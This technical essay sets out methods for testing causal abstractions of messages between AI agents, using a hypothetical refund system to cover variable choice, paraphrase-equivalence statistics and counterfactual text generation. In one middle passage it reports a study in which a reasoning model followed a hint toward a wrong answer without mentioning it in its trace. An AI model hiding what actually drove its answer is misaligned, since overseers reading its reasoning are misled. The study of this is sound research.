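Looking up the order and checking the photo of the scratch don't depend on each other, but the refund depends on both and the e-mail depends on the refund. If the value of a plan is its steps and their dependencies, plans A and B have the same value. The four steps have 24 possible orders, and only these two respect the dependencies. A plan that issued the refund before looking up the order would need a different value, although it contains the same steps. The steps also have details, such as the amount of the refund, which need their own fields.

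If the sender doesn't state the dependencies, a person or a language model has to infer them. The experimenter can measure errors by comparing the arrows in the extracted graph with those a person draws. A natural mistake would be to assume that each step depends on the one before it. This would add an arrow from the order to the photo in plan A and the reverse arrow in plan B, so the two plans would get different values.

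Two plans that list the same independent steps in a different order may still lead to different results. If the receiver can make only three tool calls, or stops at the first error, the order may affect which steps it finishes. Whether the results differ also depends on the outcome chosen. The complete log of actions will always differ between the two plans, but the customer's refund may be the same.

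### Free reports

The message about the kettle contains a fact (12 days), a degree of confidence ("appears to show") and a recommendation, so its value is best written as a list, such as (12 days, uncertain, refund), in which each entry is a separate variable.

Keeping the variables separate matters most when they usually change together. Suppose the sender recommends a refund whenever the date is inside the window, and the receiver follows the recommendation. A high-level model that contains only the date will predict every ordinary decision correctly and pass a test that swaps complete messages. Changing "12 days" to "45 days" while leaving the recommendation in place would show that the date has no effect of its own. However, the sender never writes that combination, so the receiver may also react to the apparent contradiction.

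Agreement on complete messages also doesn't show which part of the text is responsible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that, in causal abstraction generally, agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions doesn't show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. An alignment is needed to specify this. In the kettle message, it could assign the number, the verb "appears" and the last sentence to separate variables. But in "She is comfortably within the refund period", the same few words express the date and the sender's confidence, and also suggest a refund. The experimenter can treat this sentence as a single variable with a combined value, or leave it out of tests that need to change the date alone.

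Poorly defined variables can also lead to mistaken conclusions in analyses that involve no swaps. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show this for standard algorithms that search data for causal relationships. Someone who ran such an algorithm on the refund system's logs with one variable for "favourable message" would face this risk.

### Influence beyond the stated content

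Even a long list of variables may omit something that affects the receiver. Macar and colleagues tested this with reasoning traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. The experiment used only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, so the traces were not messages between agents.

The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered each question 100 times under each condition. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

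They then cut the trace off after its first sentence, put this fragment after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

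A list of the propositions in such a trace would include the reasoning steps, but not the hint, the facts the model failed to recall, or the places where it didn't go back to check. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices.

The 40 questions included only those where the hint worked, so they don't show how often hints have this effect. Each trace also ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that ends in B probably contains steps that favour B even without a hint. Comparing these traces with ones that reached B without a hint would help separate the effect of the hint from the effect of selecting traces that end in B.

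An experimenter could run a similar test on the refund system. Suppose the sender's instructions sometimes include a note that the manager wants fewer refunds. The experimenter collects messages written with and without the note, pairs one of each that have the same value, and gives them to a receiver that never sees the note. If the refund rates differ between the two groups, the note changed the messages in a way that the value scheme doesn't record.

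### Extractors that do the receiver's work

To catch such influences, researchers can ask a capable language model to judge the whole message, or train an extractor on the receiver's past decisions. An extractor that outputs "should be refunded" can take account of the hedge, the tone and anything else in the text. But a high-level model that predicts a refund whenever the extractor outputs "should be refunded" explains very little, because the extractor has already decided the claim. If the prediction matches the receiver's decision, that shows only that the extractor and the receiver tend to decide alike.

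In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for neural networks. To find a high-level variable inside a network, researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. They adjust the map until the network's answers match those of the high-level model. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, so a match would give no information about how the network works.

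The researchers also tried flexible maps on networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, by naming the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of the swaps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

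The maps in these experiments both read activations and write new ones, so they can add information that the network would not have used. A language model that rewrites messages poses the same risk. If an experimenter asks it to change a message from "should be refunded" to "should be refused", it can also add anything else that might persuade the receiver.

Limiting the map to simple functions does not fully remove the danger. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, but a linear map can combine it with a direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate makes the model write "are" instead of "is" when the source sentence is about a woman, as if gender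 determined the number of the verb. They report that a standard search method found such combinations in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

The same thing can happen with messages about kettles and lamps. Suppose the receiver's decision depends only on the claim's date, but the value map records only the product, and the rewriting model copies the date whenever it swaps the product. If all the kettle claims are recent and all the lamp claims are old, every swap will change the decision. The experiment will then wrongly support a high-level model in which the shop refunds kettles but not lamps.

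Replying to the 2025 result in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense if any map is allowed. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in untested cases, and a contrived map gives little reason to expect this. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers to altered questions, such as ones with prices in a different currency. Experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues provide some support. The flexible map performed badly on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences, but it generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the choice of test cases matters.

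In the refund system, a good test is to hold the value map fixed and change the receiver's rule. Suppose a message says the purchase was 20 days ago, and the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. An extractor that returns "20 days" gives the same value as before, and the high-level model predicts a refusal once its threshold is changed to 14. An extractor that learned from earlier decisions to return "should be refunded" will still return that, so the prediction will be wrong.

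In the basic refund model, the value map assigns "yes" or "no" by comparing the date with the 30-day limit, which is a small part of what the receiver should do. This is less serious than including a general judgement about the claim, since anyone can check the calculation. But it would be better to use the number of days as the message's value and leave the comparison to the decision equation. The model's predictions are then more precise. Changing 12 days to 20 should make no difference, and changing 30 to 31 should turn a refund into a refusal.

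To make the problem less likely, the extractor should not see the receiver's instructions or decisions, and it should return only content that a reader could point to in the message. The experimenter can also repeat the test with a receiver instructed to decide by product instead of date. If the date model still seems to predict this receiver's decisions, the method would probably have supported the date model for any receiver.

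### Choosing variables for a purpose

Which variables to extract from a message depends on what the analyst wants to know, and a rule for extraction can't determine that. A shop's accountant may want to know how the amount in a message affects refunds, while a fraud investigator may care whether the sender checked the receipt. They would give the same message different values, and neither would be wrong. Analysts have to define the variables before they start any causal analysis, so they can't get the definitions from it.

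James Woodward accepts that researchers who use different variables will often reach different causal conclusions, but he argues that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for them. Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that Woodward's account of explanation, which is based on interventions, places no effective limits on the variables. As a result, it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favours ones that are too abstract. For messages, the most detailed description would be the exact text, and an overly abstract one would be "a message that leads to a refund".

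An investigator's purpose guides the choice of variable but doesn't determine the result of testing it. The fraud investigator can choose "the sender checked the receipt" as a variable and predict that changing it from true to false will lower the refund rate. If the rate stays the same, the prediction was wrong. If the rate falls after "I have not seen the receipt" but not after "receipt not verified", the variable is too coarse for this receiver.

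Two investigators who use different variables can both be right if each set of predictions holds. Other researchers can check the predictions only if they can assign the same values, so an experimenter should publish the code, the written definition of each variable, and a set of messages labelled by people.

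## Testing whether paraphrases are equivalent

For different wordings of the same content, the condition on the value map amounts to *paraphrase invariance*: the receiver's answers follow the same distribution whichever wording it reads. Nobody can try every wording, so an experimenter has to test a sample:

1. Write down the value map, the receiver's context, and the largest difference in outcomes that would still count as equivalent.
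2. Collect several wordings for one value.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the receiver's answers check that each wording keeps the value.
4. Give each wording to the receiver many times, always in the same context and in a new conversation.
5. Run one of the wordings as two separate batches, to find out how much the answers vary when the text stays the same.
6. Compare the wordings, and judge the differences against that variation.

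The most realistic wordings come from the sender. If it samples its words, running it 20 more times on the kettle claim will produce different messages about the same purchase. If these messages are all very similar, the experimenter can write others or generate them with a language model.

The result of a paraphrase test depends on how much the paraphrases change the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword between 5% and 60% of the text in patient descriptions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient should visit a clinic. The answer changed in 5% of cases with the lightest rewording and in 13% with the heaviest. A test that uses only light paraphrases can therefore make a receiver look more stable than it is.

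In the fourth step, alternating between the wordings is better than finishing one before starting the next, because if the provider updates a hosted model halfway through, the update will affect all the wordings about equally.

### Same meaning and same effect

Researchers have developed automatic checks of whether two texts mean the same thing, mostly to measure how uncertain a model is. They sample several of the model's answers to one question and group them by meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as having the same meaning if each *entails* the other, so that a reader could infer either one from the other. They judge entailment in the context of the question. The word "Paris" alone states nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

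A small language model labels each direction of the comparison as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the two answers count as equivalent only if both labels are entailment. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the method was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. These answers were often only a few words long, and the classifier has more chances to make a mistake on a message with several sentences.

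Two-way entailment is so strict that it can separate answers that agree. In one example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two answers describe the heating of ice in different orders. In another, both answers describe mammals correctly, but one adds "like humans and dogs". The paper treats this as a fault and proposes comparing embeddings instead. For messages, the strictness is useful because an added detail could influence the receiver.

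The usual measure for embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used it in *Thought Anchors* to study which sentences in a reasoning trace affect the final answer. They generated 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 without it, and discarded those in which the model had replaced the sentence with a similar one. Their threshold for "similar" was 0.8, the median similarity in the data. Half the pairs fall above a median by definition, so this threshold can pick out clearly different sentences, but it doesn't ensure that two sentences above it are paraphrases.

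Paraphrases can also fall below a similarity threshold. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that answers with the same meaning can be far apart in embedding space if their wording differs. A threshold also doesn't divide texts into consistent groups. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28.

None of these methods replaces a human reader. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment-based and embedding-based groupings with groupings made by a person. Both kinds of method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

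If the value map depends only on what a message asserts, two messages that entail each other must have the same value. They may still affect a receiver differently, in which case they aren't equivalent for that receiver. For example, the invented receiver might grant 96% of refunds when a message contains "the claim is on time" but 84% when it contains "the claim is not late", perhaps because the word "late" often comes before a refusal.

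Messages with different meanings can also have the same effect. "12 days ago" and "20 days ago" contradict each other, but a receiver that follows the 30-day rule will treat them alike. The refund map assigns "yes" to both, so the full condition covers this pair too, and testing only paraphrases of "12 days ago" tests only part of that condition.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests a criterion closer to equivalence of effect, in which two texts could count as equivalent when a suitably prompted language model gives them identical scores. If the scoring model isn't the receiver, however, this test shows only which texts the scoring model treats alike.

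Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that meaning-preserving edits can change a model's answers. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 multiple-choice questions about patients. The model changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence in each question and 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender instead, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a paraphrase test has to measure separately.

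### Variation between identical runs

If the receiver grants a refund with probability 0.96 each time it reads the plain message, the refund rate over 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about 2 percentage points. The difference between two such batches has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.8 points. Two batches with identical text will therefore differ by chance by up to about 5.4 points in 95% of cases, so a gap of 3 points between two wordings would be no evidence that the wording matters.

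This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the receiver doesn't change. The repeated batch checks both assumptions. If the plain message leads to 96 refunds in one batch and 82 in the next, something other than the wording has changed, and the experimenter needs to find out what it was before comparing different texts.

Suppose the figures for the kettle messages came from 100 runs each, with 96 refunds for the plain wording and 78 for the hedged one. The difference is 18 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

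0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 0.18 ± 0.09,

or about 9 to 27 points. The interval excludes zero, so the two wordings are not equivalent for this receiver.

A *permutation test* leads to the same conclusion without the normal approximation. If the wording made no difference, the labels "plain" and "hedged" would be interchangeable. The experimenter shuffles them among the 200 answers many times and counts how often the gap is at least the observed 18 points in either direction. With 174 refunds among the answers, this would happen in about 2 of every 10,000 shuffles.

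*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this test to replies of any length. The method samples several replies to the original text and several to the altered one, and turns each reply into an embedding. It then compares the similarities among replies to the original text with the similarities between those replies and the replies to the altered text. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, and shuffling the replies shows how large the divergence would be by chance.

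In one demonstration, a medical question followed an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, the effect size was 0.22 with "doctor", which was not statistically significant, and 0.32 with "comedian", which was highly significant. An effect size well above zero can therefore arise from sampling alone, so it is hard to interpret without the shuffled comparison.

The choice of similarity measure limits what this test can find. Rauba and colleagues note that a non-significant result means only that the similarity scores showed no detectable shift. Two replies that are identical except that one says "refund" and the other "refuse" may have very similar embeddings, so a study of refunds should record the decision directly.

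Random variation between runs is also too low a standard for judging the effect of a change in content. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit to descriptions of patients, including changes of gender and tone, on three questions and two models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit had an effect larger than the variation between repeated runs. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing a similar amount of text. An experimenter who skips the paraphrase test could easily mistake sensitivity to wording for an effect of the change in content.

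### Showing that wordings are equivalent

If a test finds no significant difference, the wordings may be equivalent, or the test may be too small. A test with ten runs per wording would usually miss even an 18-point difference. To show equivalence, the experimenter has to choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies within it.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the difference between the wordings is at or above the margin's upper limit, and the other that it is at or below the lower limit. The wordings count as equivalent if both tests reject, which at the 5% level happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

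For refund rates near 95% and a margin of 5 points, 100 runs per wording are not enough. Even if both wordings led to exactly 95 refunds, the 90% interval would run from −5.1 to +5.1 points. The number of runs needed for each wording is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 411,

or about 410. The first 1.645 comes from the 5% tests. The second comes from requiring *power* of 90%, which is the probability that two wordings with exactly the same effect will pass. With 410 runs each, the interval extends 2.5 points on either side of the observed difference, so the wordings pass if their observed rates are less than 2.5 points apart.

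Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of runs the experimenter needs, to about 1,650 per wording. Chance variation is also greater when the receiver's decisions are more evenly split. If it grants half the refunds, a 5-point margin requires about 2,160 runs per wording.

The margin depends on the purpose of the test, and statistics can't determine it. A shop with 10,000 claims a month may find a 5-point difference unacceptable, because a change of wording could alter 500 decisions. For a test of the high-level model, the margin should be small compared with the expected effect of the value. If changing "yes" to "no" lowers the refund rate by 80 points, a 5-point difference due to wording hardly matters, but it would be a serious problem if the effect were only 8 points.

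Two paraphrases can each be equivalent to a third, within a margin, without being equivalent to each other. For example, if the margin is 5 points and three wordings have true refund rates of 95%, 91% and 87%, the second is equivalent to both the first and the third, but the first and third differ by 8 points. The experimenter therefore has to compare every pair, which means ten comparisons for five wordings.

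Across ten comparisons, some differences may appear by chance. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. This reduces false alarms but also makes real differences harder to detect, so finding no significant difference under the stricter threshold is even weaker evidence that the wordings are equivalent.

Averaging over different claims can also hide a difference. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used a standard test to compare models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. It warns that the result can be non-significant even when a model changes many answers, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. In the refund system, hedging could lower the refund rate by 10 points for kettles and raise it by 10 points for lamps, leaving the average unchanged. The condition applies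 to each context separately, so paraphrases should be compared within each context.

### Paraphrased reasoning traces

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that paraphrasing a model's reasoning could change its performance while preserving nearly all the content. They used nine open-weight reasoning models and problems that all nine had solved: 600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's reasoning at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, edited the text before each cut, and had the same model continue from there eight times.

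There were seven kinds of edit. Two were meant to be harmless: paraphrasing all the reasoning so far, and adding a correct step from another model. Two added noise, either random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of an unrelated train of thought. The models wrote about 2.9 million continuations in total.

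The models usually recovered from all of these edits, and in most cases at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. But paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The table gives the scores for maths problems when the edit came after the first 10% of the reasoning. The added step is a useful comparison because it also interrupts the model with correct text but leaves the earlier wording unchanged.

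| Model | After paraphrasing | After one added correct step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.1% | 85.1% | −6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.3% | 97.4% | −11.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.9% | 93.3% | −15.4 |
| Nemotron-Llama-8B | 80.4% | 99.3% | −18.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.3% | 99.0% | −17.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.3% | 91.9% | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.2% | 98.8% | −15.6 |
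| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.5% | 99.6% | −0.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 99.4% | −0.3 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to three models but a large difference to most of the others, so whether a paraphrase is equivalent to the original depends on the model that reads it. Paraphrasing had less effect when it came later in the reasoning. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the score after paraphrasing rose to 96.9% when the paraphrase came after 90% of the reasoning.

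Faulty paraphrases probably explain only part of the loss in accuracy. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased traces in each subject with their originals and judged 93% equivalent in maths, 98% in science and 92% in logic. If 7% of the maths paraphrases for the 14B model were faulty and all of them led to wrong answers, they would account for less than half of its 17.7-point loss.

von Recum and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". In unedited reasoning, a classifier found doubt in a proportion of 0.153 of sentences. In the paraphrased text it was 0.068, although the instructions for the paraphrasing model were to preserve every piece of information. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, with a proportion of 0.076 in the next 20 sentences.

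The models also tended to write shorter traces after paraphrasing. When the paraphrase came after the first 10%, four out of five models wrote traces that were 59–61% shorter, according to the paper's main text. In its table of all nine models, seven wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, but those of Nemotron-Llama-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus became more than three times as long. The Phi model also wrote far longer traces after every other edit, so its increase may have little to do with paraphrasing.

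The loss of doubt may not be the main reason for the lower accuracy. When the researchers restored one expression of doubt on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after the edit, the share of problems with mostly correct continuations rose by an average of 3 percentage points for early paraphrases and only 0.2 points for the latest ones. The paraphrases had also changed many other things about the style, and the models' activations differed between the paraphrases and the originals.

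These were edits to a model's own reasoning, and the results may not transfer to messages from another agent. A model continuing a text tends strongly to match its style, but a receiver that reads a report and answers "refund" or "refuse" does not have to continue the report. The paraphrases also replaced all the earlier text, while the other edits changed or added a single step, so part of the difference may come from the amount of new text.

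### When the test fails

The hedged kettle message contains both "appears" and "about", so the first step is to establish which feature of the wording makes the difference. The experimenter can compare four versions of the message, one with both words, one with neither, one with only "appears" and one with only "about", to estimate the effect of each word and see whether the two reinforce each other.

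Yang and colleagues compare this problem to medical studies in which one treatment has several versions, and they adopt three responses from that literature. Researchers can define the treatment more narrowly, show that its effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average effect. When the treatment is a message, they can narrow the definition in two ways.

One option is to add a variable for the sender's stated confidence. The new map needs its own test with new wordings, since "appears to be" and "I can't be certain, but" may also have different effects. The number of runs grows quickly. Four values, with five wordings each and 410 runs per wording, require 8,200 answers from the receiver for a single context.

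The other option is to allow only plain wordings. This takes little effort and may be enough for a question about dates, but the experimenter should report what share of the sender's messages it excludes.

An experimenter who needs to include every wording can report an average over a specified intervention kernel. If the kernel matches how often the sender uses each wording, the average will become outdated when someone instructs the sender to hedge more often.

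A more modest option is to show that the effect has the same direction in every tested wording. The experimenter changes "yes" to "no" in each wording separately and checks whether the refund rate falls every time. If it does, late dates lower the chance of a refund in all the tested wordings, even if the size of the fall varies.

### Hedges as content or form

Whether a hedge such as "appears to" is part of a message's content or only its form depends on the test for equivalence. Under two-way entailment it is content, because "The customer bought the kettle 12 days ago" supports "The customer appears to have bought the kettle 12 days ago", but the hedged sentence doesn't support the unhedged one. The refund map uses only the date, so under that test the hedge is form.

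The sender's past messages can help decide which description is better. If dates are wrong one time in ten in hedged messages and one time in a hundred in plain ones, the hedge is evidence about the claim, and a receiver that refuses more of the hedged claims is using the message sensibly. If dates are wrong equally often in both, the hedge is a habit of the sender, and customers lose refunds because of it. These error rates affect how we judge the receiver, but not the result of the paraphrase test.

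Other receivers may ignore hedges. Yang and colleagues added expressions such as "maybe" and "I think" to 100 descriptions of patients and found no significant effect on two Llama models beyond that of a paraphrase. They caution that this doesn't prove there is no effect, especially with so few cases. It is therefore safer to record hedging as a separate field from the start. If the plain and hedged wordings pass the equivalence test, the experimenter can merge them later without rereading all the messages.

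## Building a message with new content and the same surface form

After choosing the values and testing the wordings, the experimenter needs a message with the new value. In the refund example, this message should change the kettle's purchase date from 12 to 45 days ago and nothing else. Suppose the base message is "The customer bought the kettle 12 days ago. She says the base arrived scratched." The table shows invented examples of what five methods might produce.

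| Method | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Move the source message | He bought the lamp 45 days ago. The shade is torn, and he no longer has the box. |
| Change one slot | The customer bought the kettle 45 days ago. She says the base arrived scratched. |
| Have a model rewrite the base message | The customer purchased the kettle 45 days ago, which is outside the refund period. She reports a scratched base. |
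| Sample the sender and keep suitable texts | The kettle is from an order 45 days ago. Customer reports a scratch on the base. |
| Compute what the sender would have written | The customer bought the kettle 45 days ago. She says the base had a scratch on arrival. |

### Moving or editing an existing message

Moving the source message also carries over its mentions of the lamp, the torn shade and the missing box. That is acceptable if the question is about the whole message, for example whether the receiver uses anything the sender tells it. It is also acceptable if the message has little other content, such as "tool failed".

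An experimenter with a large log can choose a source message that differs less from the base message. A shop with 10,000 claims a month has probably heard from someone who returned a scratched kettle after 45 days. The sender actually wrote that message, and it may differ from the base message in little except the date.

Changing one slot gives the tightest control, because every character outside the slot stays the same. It works best for tool outputs with typed fields and for facts that appear in only one place. But the experimenter has to find everything that depends on the slot. If a record contains both an order date and the number of days since the order, the experimenter has to change both and remove phrases such as "comfortably within the refund period".

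### Rewriting with a model

If the content is spread over several sentences, someone has to rewrite the message. Researchers used to rely on people for this. CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, contains restaurant reviews and versions that people edited to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service. A language model can make such edits much faster, but it may also make unrequested changes. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, for example, the edited text expressed less doubt.

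*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several methods could revise a student's text to earn a different score on one criterion while staying close to the original. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. Validity is the agreement between the intended score and a grading model's score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

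| Method | Similarity, summaries | Validity, summaries | Similarity, essays | Validity, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-Edit | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| In-Context Learning | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Identify-and-Replace | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Gumbel Machine | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

On the summaries, Identify-and-Replace preserved the most text, but the scores of its rewritten texts agreed with the intended scores hardly better than chance. The Gumbel Machine had the highest validity on both datasets. It reuses the randomness behind the original text, as explained below, but it also uses a model that the researchers trained on scored student writing, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributed. Its edits still amounted to about 61% of the length of a summary.

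Changing a date takes fewer edits than improving an essay, so a rewritten refund message will probably stay closer to its original. The experimenter should still measure the similarity and check the new date separately, since high similarity doesn't guarantee the right date, or the reverse. It also helps to have the same model rewrite the base message with the date unchanged, so that both texts share the model's writing patterns and the comparison is fairer.

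### Sampling the sender

The fourth method uses only the sender's own wording. Rerunning the sender on the original kettle claim would be a poor way to get a late date, because the sender would write "45 days" only by mistake. If it did so once in 200 runs, collecting 20 such messages would take about 4,000 runs. The mistakes might also be more common in hedged messages, so the collected messages would differ from the base message in tone as well as date.

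A better method is to change the date on the receipt, run the sender on the edited receipt, and keep the messages that contain the correct new date. The experimenter can also keep only those that include the scratch and are as hedged as the base message. The remaining differences are ordinary variation in the sender's wording. This is the right method for estimating the effect of a date change across the sender's usual messages, but for that estimate the experimenter should filter on the date alone, because further filtering changes how often each wording occurs.

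### Holding the sender's randomness fixed

The fifth method is for questions about one particular message. Researchers change the input and reuse the random draws from the original run. If they used new draws with the edited receipt, the message might also change in ways unrelated to the date.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. At each step, a language model gives every *token* (a word or part of a word) a score, and ordinary sampling picks a token with probability proportional to e^score. The trick produces the same probabilities by adding an independent random number g, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to each score. The token with the highest total wins:

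next token = the v that maximises score(v) + g(v).

All the randomness is now in the numbers g, which the experimenter can store and add to the scores the model computes for a different input. In a hypothetical example, the sender is choosing between "clearly" and "apparently".

| | "clearly" | "apparently" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the 12-day receipt | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Random number | 0.3 | 1.9 |
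| Total | 2.3 | **2.9** |
| Score with the 45-day receipt | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Total with the same random number | 2.5 | **3.0** |

The sender writes "apparently" both times. If new random numbers were drawn, it would write "clearly" 75% of the time for the 45-day receipt, since 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) = 0.75.

If nobody stored the random numbers, the experimenter can infer possible values from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues draw numbers at random under the condition that each token in the text has the highest total at its position. Many sets of numbers meet this condition, so one message has many possible counterfactuals. In the example, the number for "apparently" must exceed the number for "clearly" by more than 1, because the score for "apparently" is 1 lower. With the new scores, the gap must be more than 1.1 for "apparently" to be chosen again. About 93% of the draws that meet the first condition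 also meet the second, so about 93% of counterfactuals keep the hedge, compared with 25% of new runs.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* provides some evidence from an agent system in which a language model configured a simulated 5G network at an operator's request and wrote a report on the result. The researchers changed the request in 100 cases and predicted the new report in different ways. One method reused the language model's random numbers and used a neural network trained to infer the randomness of the network environment. GPT-4 judged this method's prediction closest to a reference report in 92 cases and chose an independent run of the whole system in the other 8. But the researchers had produced the references by re-running the environment with its original random seed, so the comparison favoured methods that preserve the original randomness and doesn't show whether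 preserving it is the right aim.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a model's output probabilities don't determine which output under one input goes with which output under another. Different ways of generating the randomness can therefore give the same probabilities but opposite answers about what the sender would have written. Beckers prefers to treat sampling as truly random. On this view, running the sender on the changed input produces a message it might have written. This also works with hosted models, whereas the Gumbel method requires control over the sampling process.

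Beckers regards the Gumbel method as adding a preference for outputs close to the original. In one of his examples, 1,000 outputs are equally likely under both inputs. A new run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the original output, but under this preference the counterfactual is certain to repeat it.

A preference for similar wording is useful in a message swap, because the experimenter wants the surface form to stay the same. But the preference comes from the experimental design, so a report on the swap should describe the text as a close variant of the sender's message, and shouldn't claim that the sender would have written it word for word.

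### When token-level counterfactuals go wrong

Reusing the random numbers favours the original tokens, even if their meaning has changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of an agent in a text-based game that meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the token-level method predicts what the agent would have done about a lion in the jungle, it raises the probability of option 2, which is now to face the lion. The agent's cautious choice in the woods therefore makes a reckless choice in the jungle more likely.

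The same could happen in the refund system if the sender reports a code. For example, "1" might mean "inside the window" on the form for kitchen goods and "outside the window" on the form for lighting. A counterfactual that changes the form but keeps the "1" would then reverse the message's meaning.

Longer texts have a further problem because the random numbers are tied to positions in the text. If the new message has an extra word near the beginning, the numbers that led to "scratched" apply to a different point in the sentence. After the extra word, reusing the original numbers may preserve the original content little better than drawing new ones.

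Ravfogel and colleagues found such unwanted changes after editing GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, and computed what the edited model would have written with the same randomness. Of the new sentences, 54.6% put the museum in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the unwanted changes to side effects of the edit or to the model's associations between places and other facts. The experiment changed the model rather than its input, but a sender given an edited receipt could similarly drop the scratch or invent a reason for the delay.

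### Counterfactuals at the level of meaning

Pona and colleagues avoid these problems by adding a variable for the meaning of a text, which they call its *abstraction*. In the game, it could be whether an action is cautious or brave. The method has three steps:

1. Find the abstraction's value in the original text, and infer the randomness behind that value, ignoring the exact tokens.
2. Combine this randomness with the changed input to get a probability for each new value.
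3. Sample texts from the model on the changed input, and weight them by how well they fit the new value.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(text | value, input) ∝ P(value | text, input) × P(text | input).

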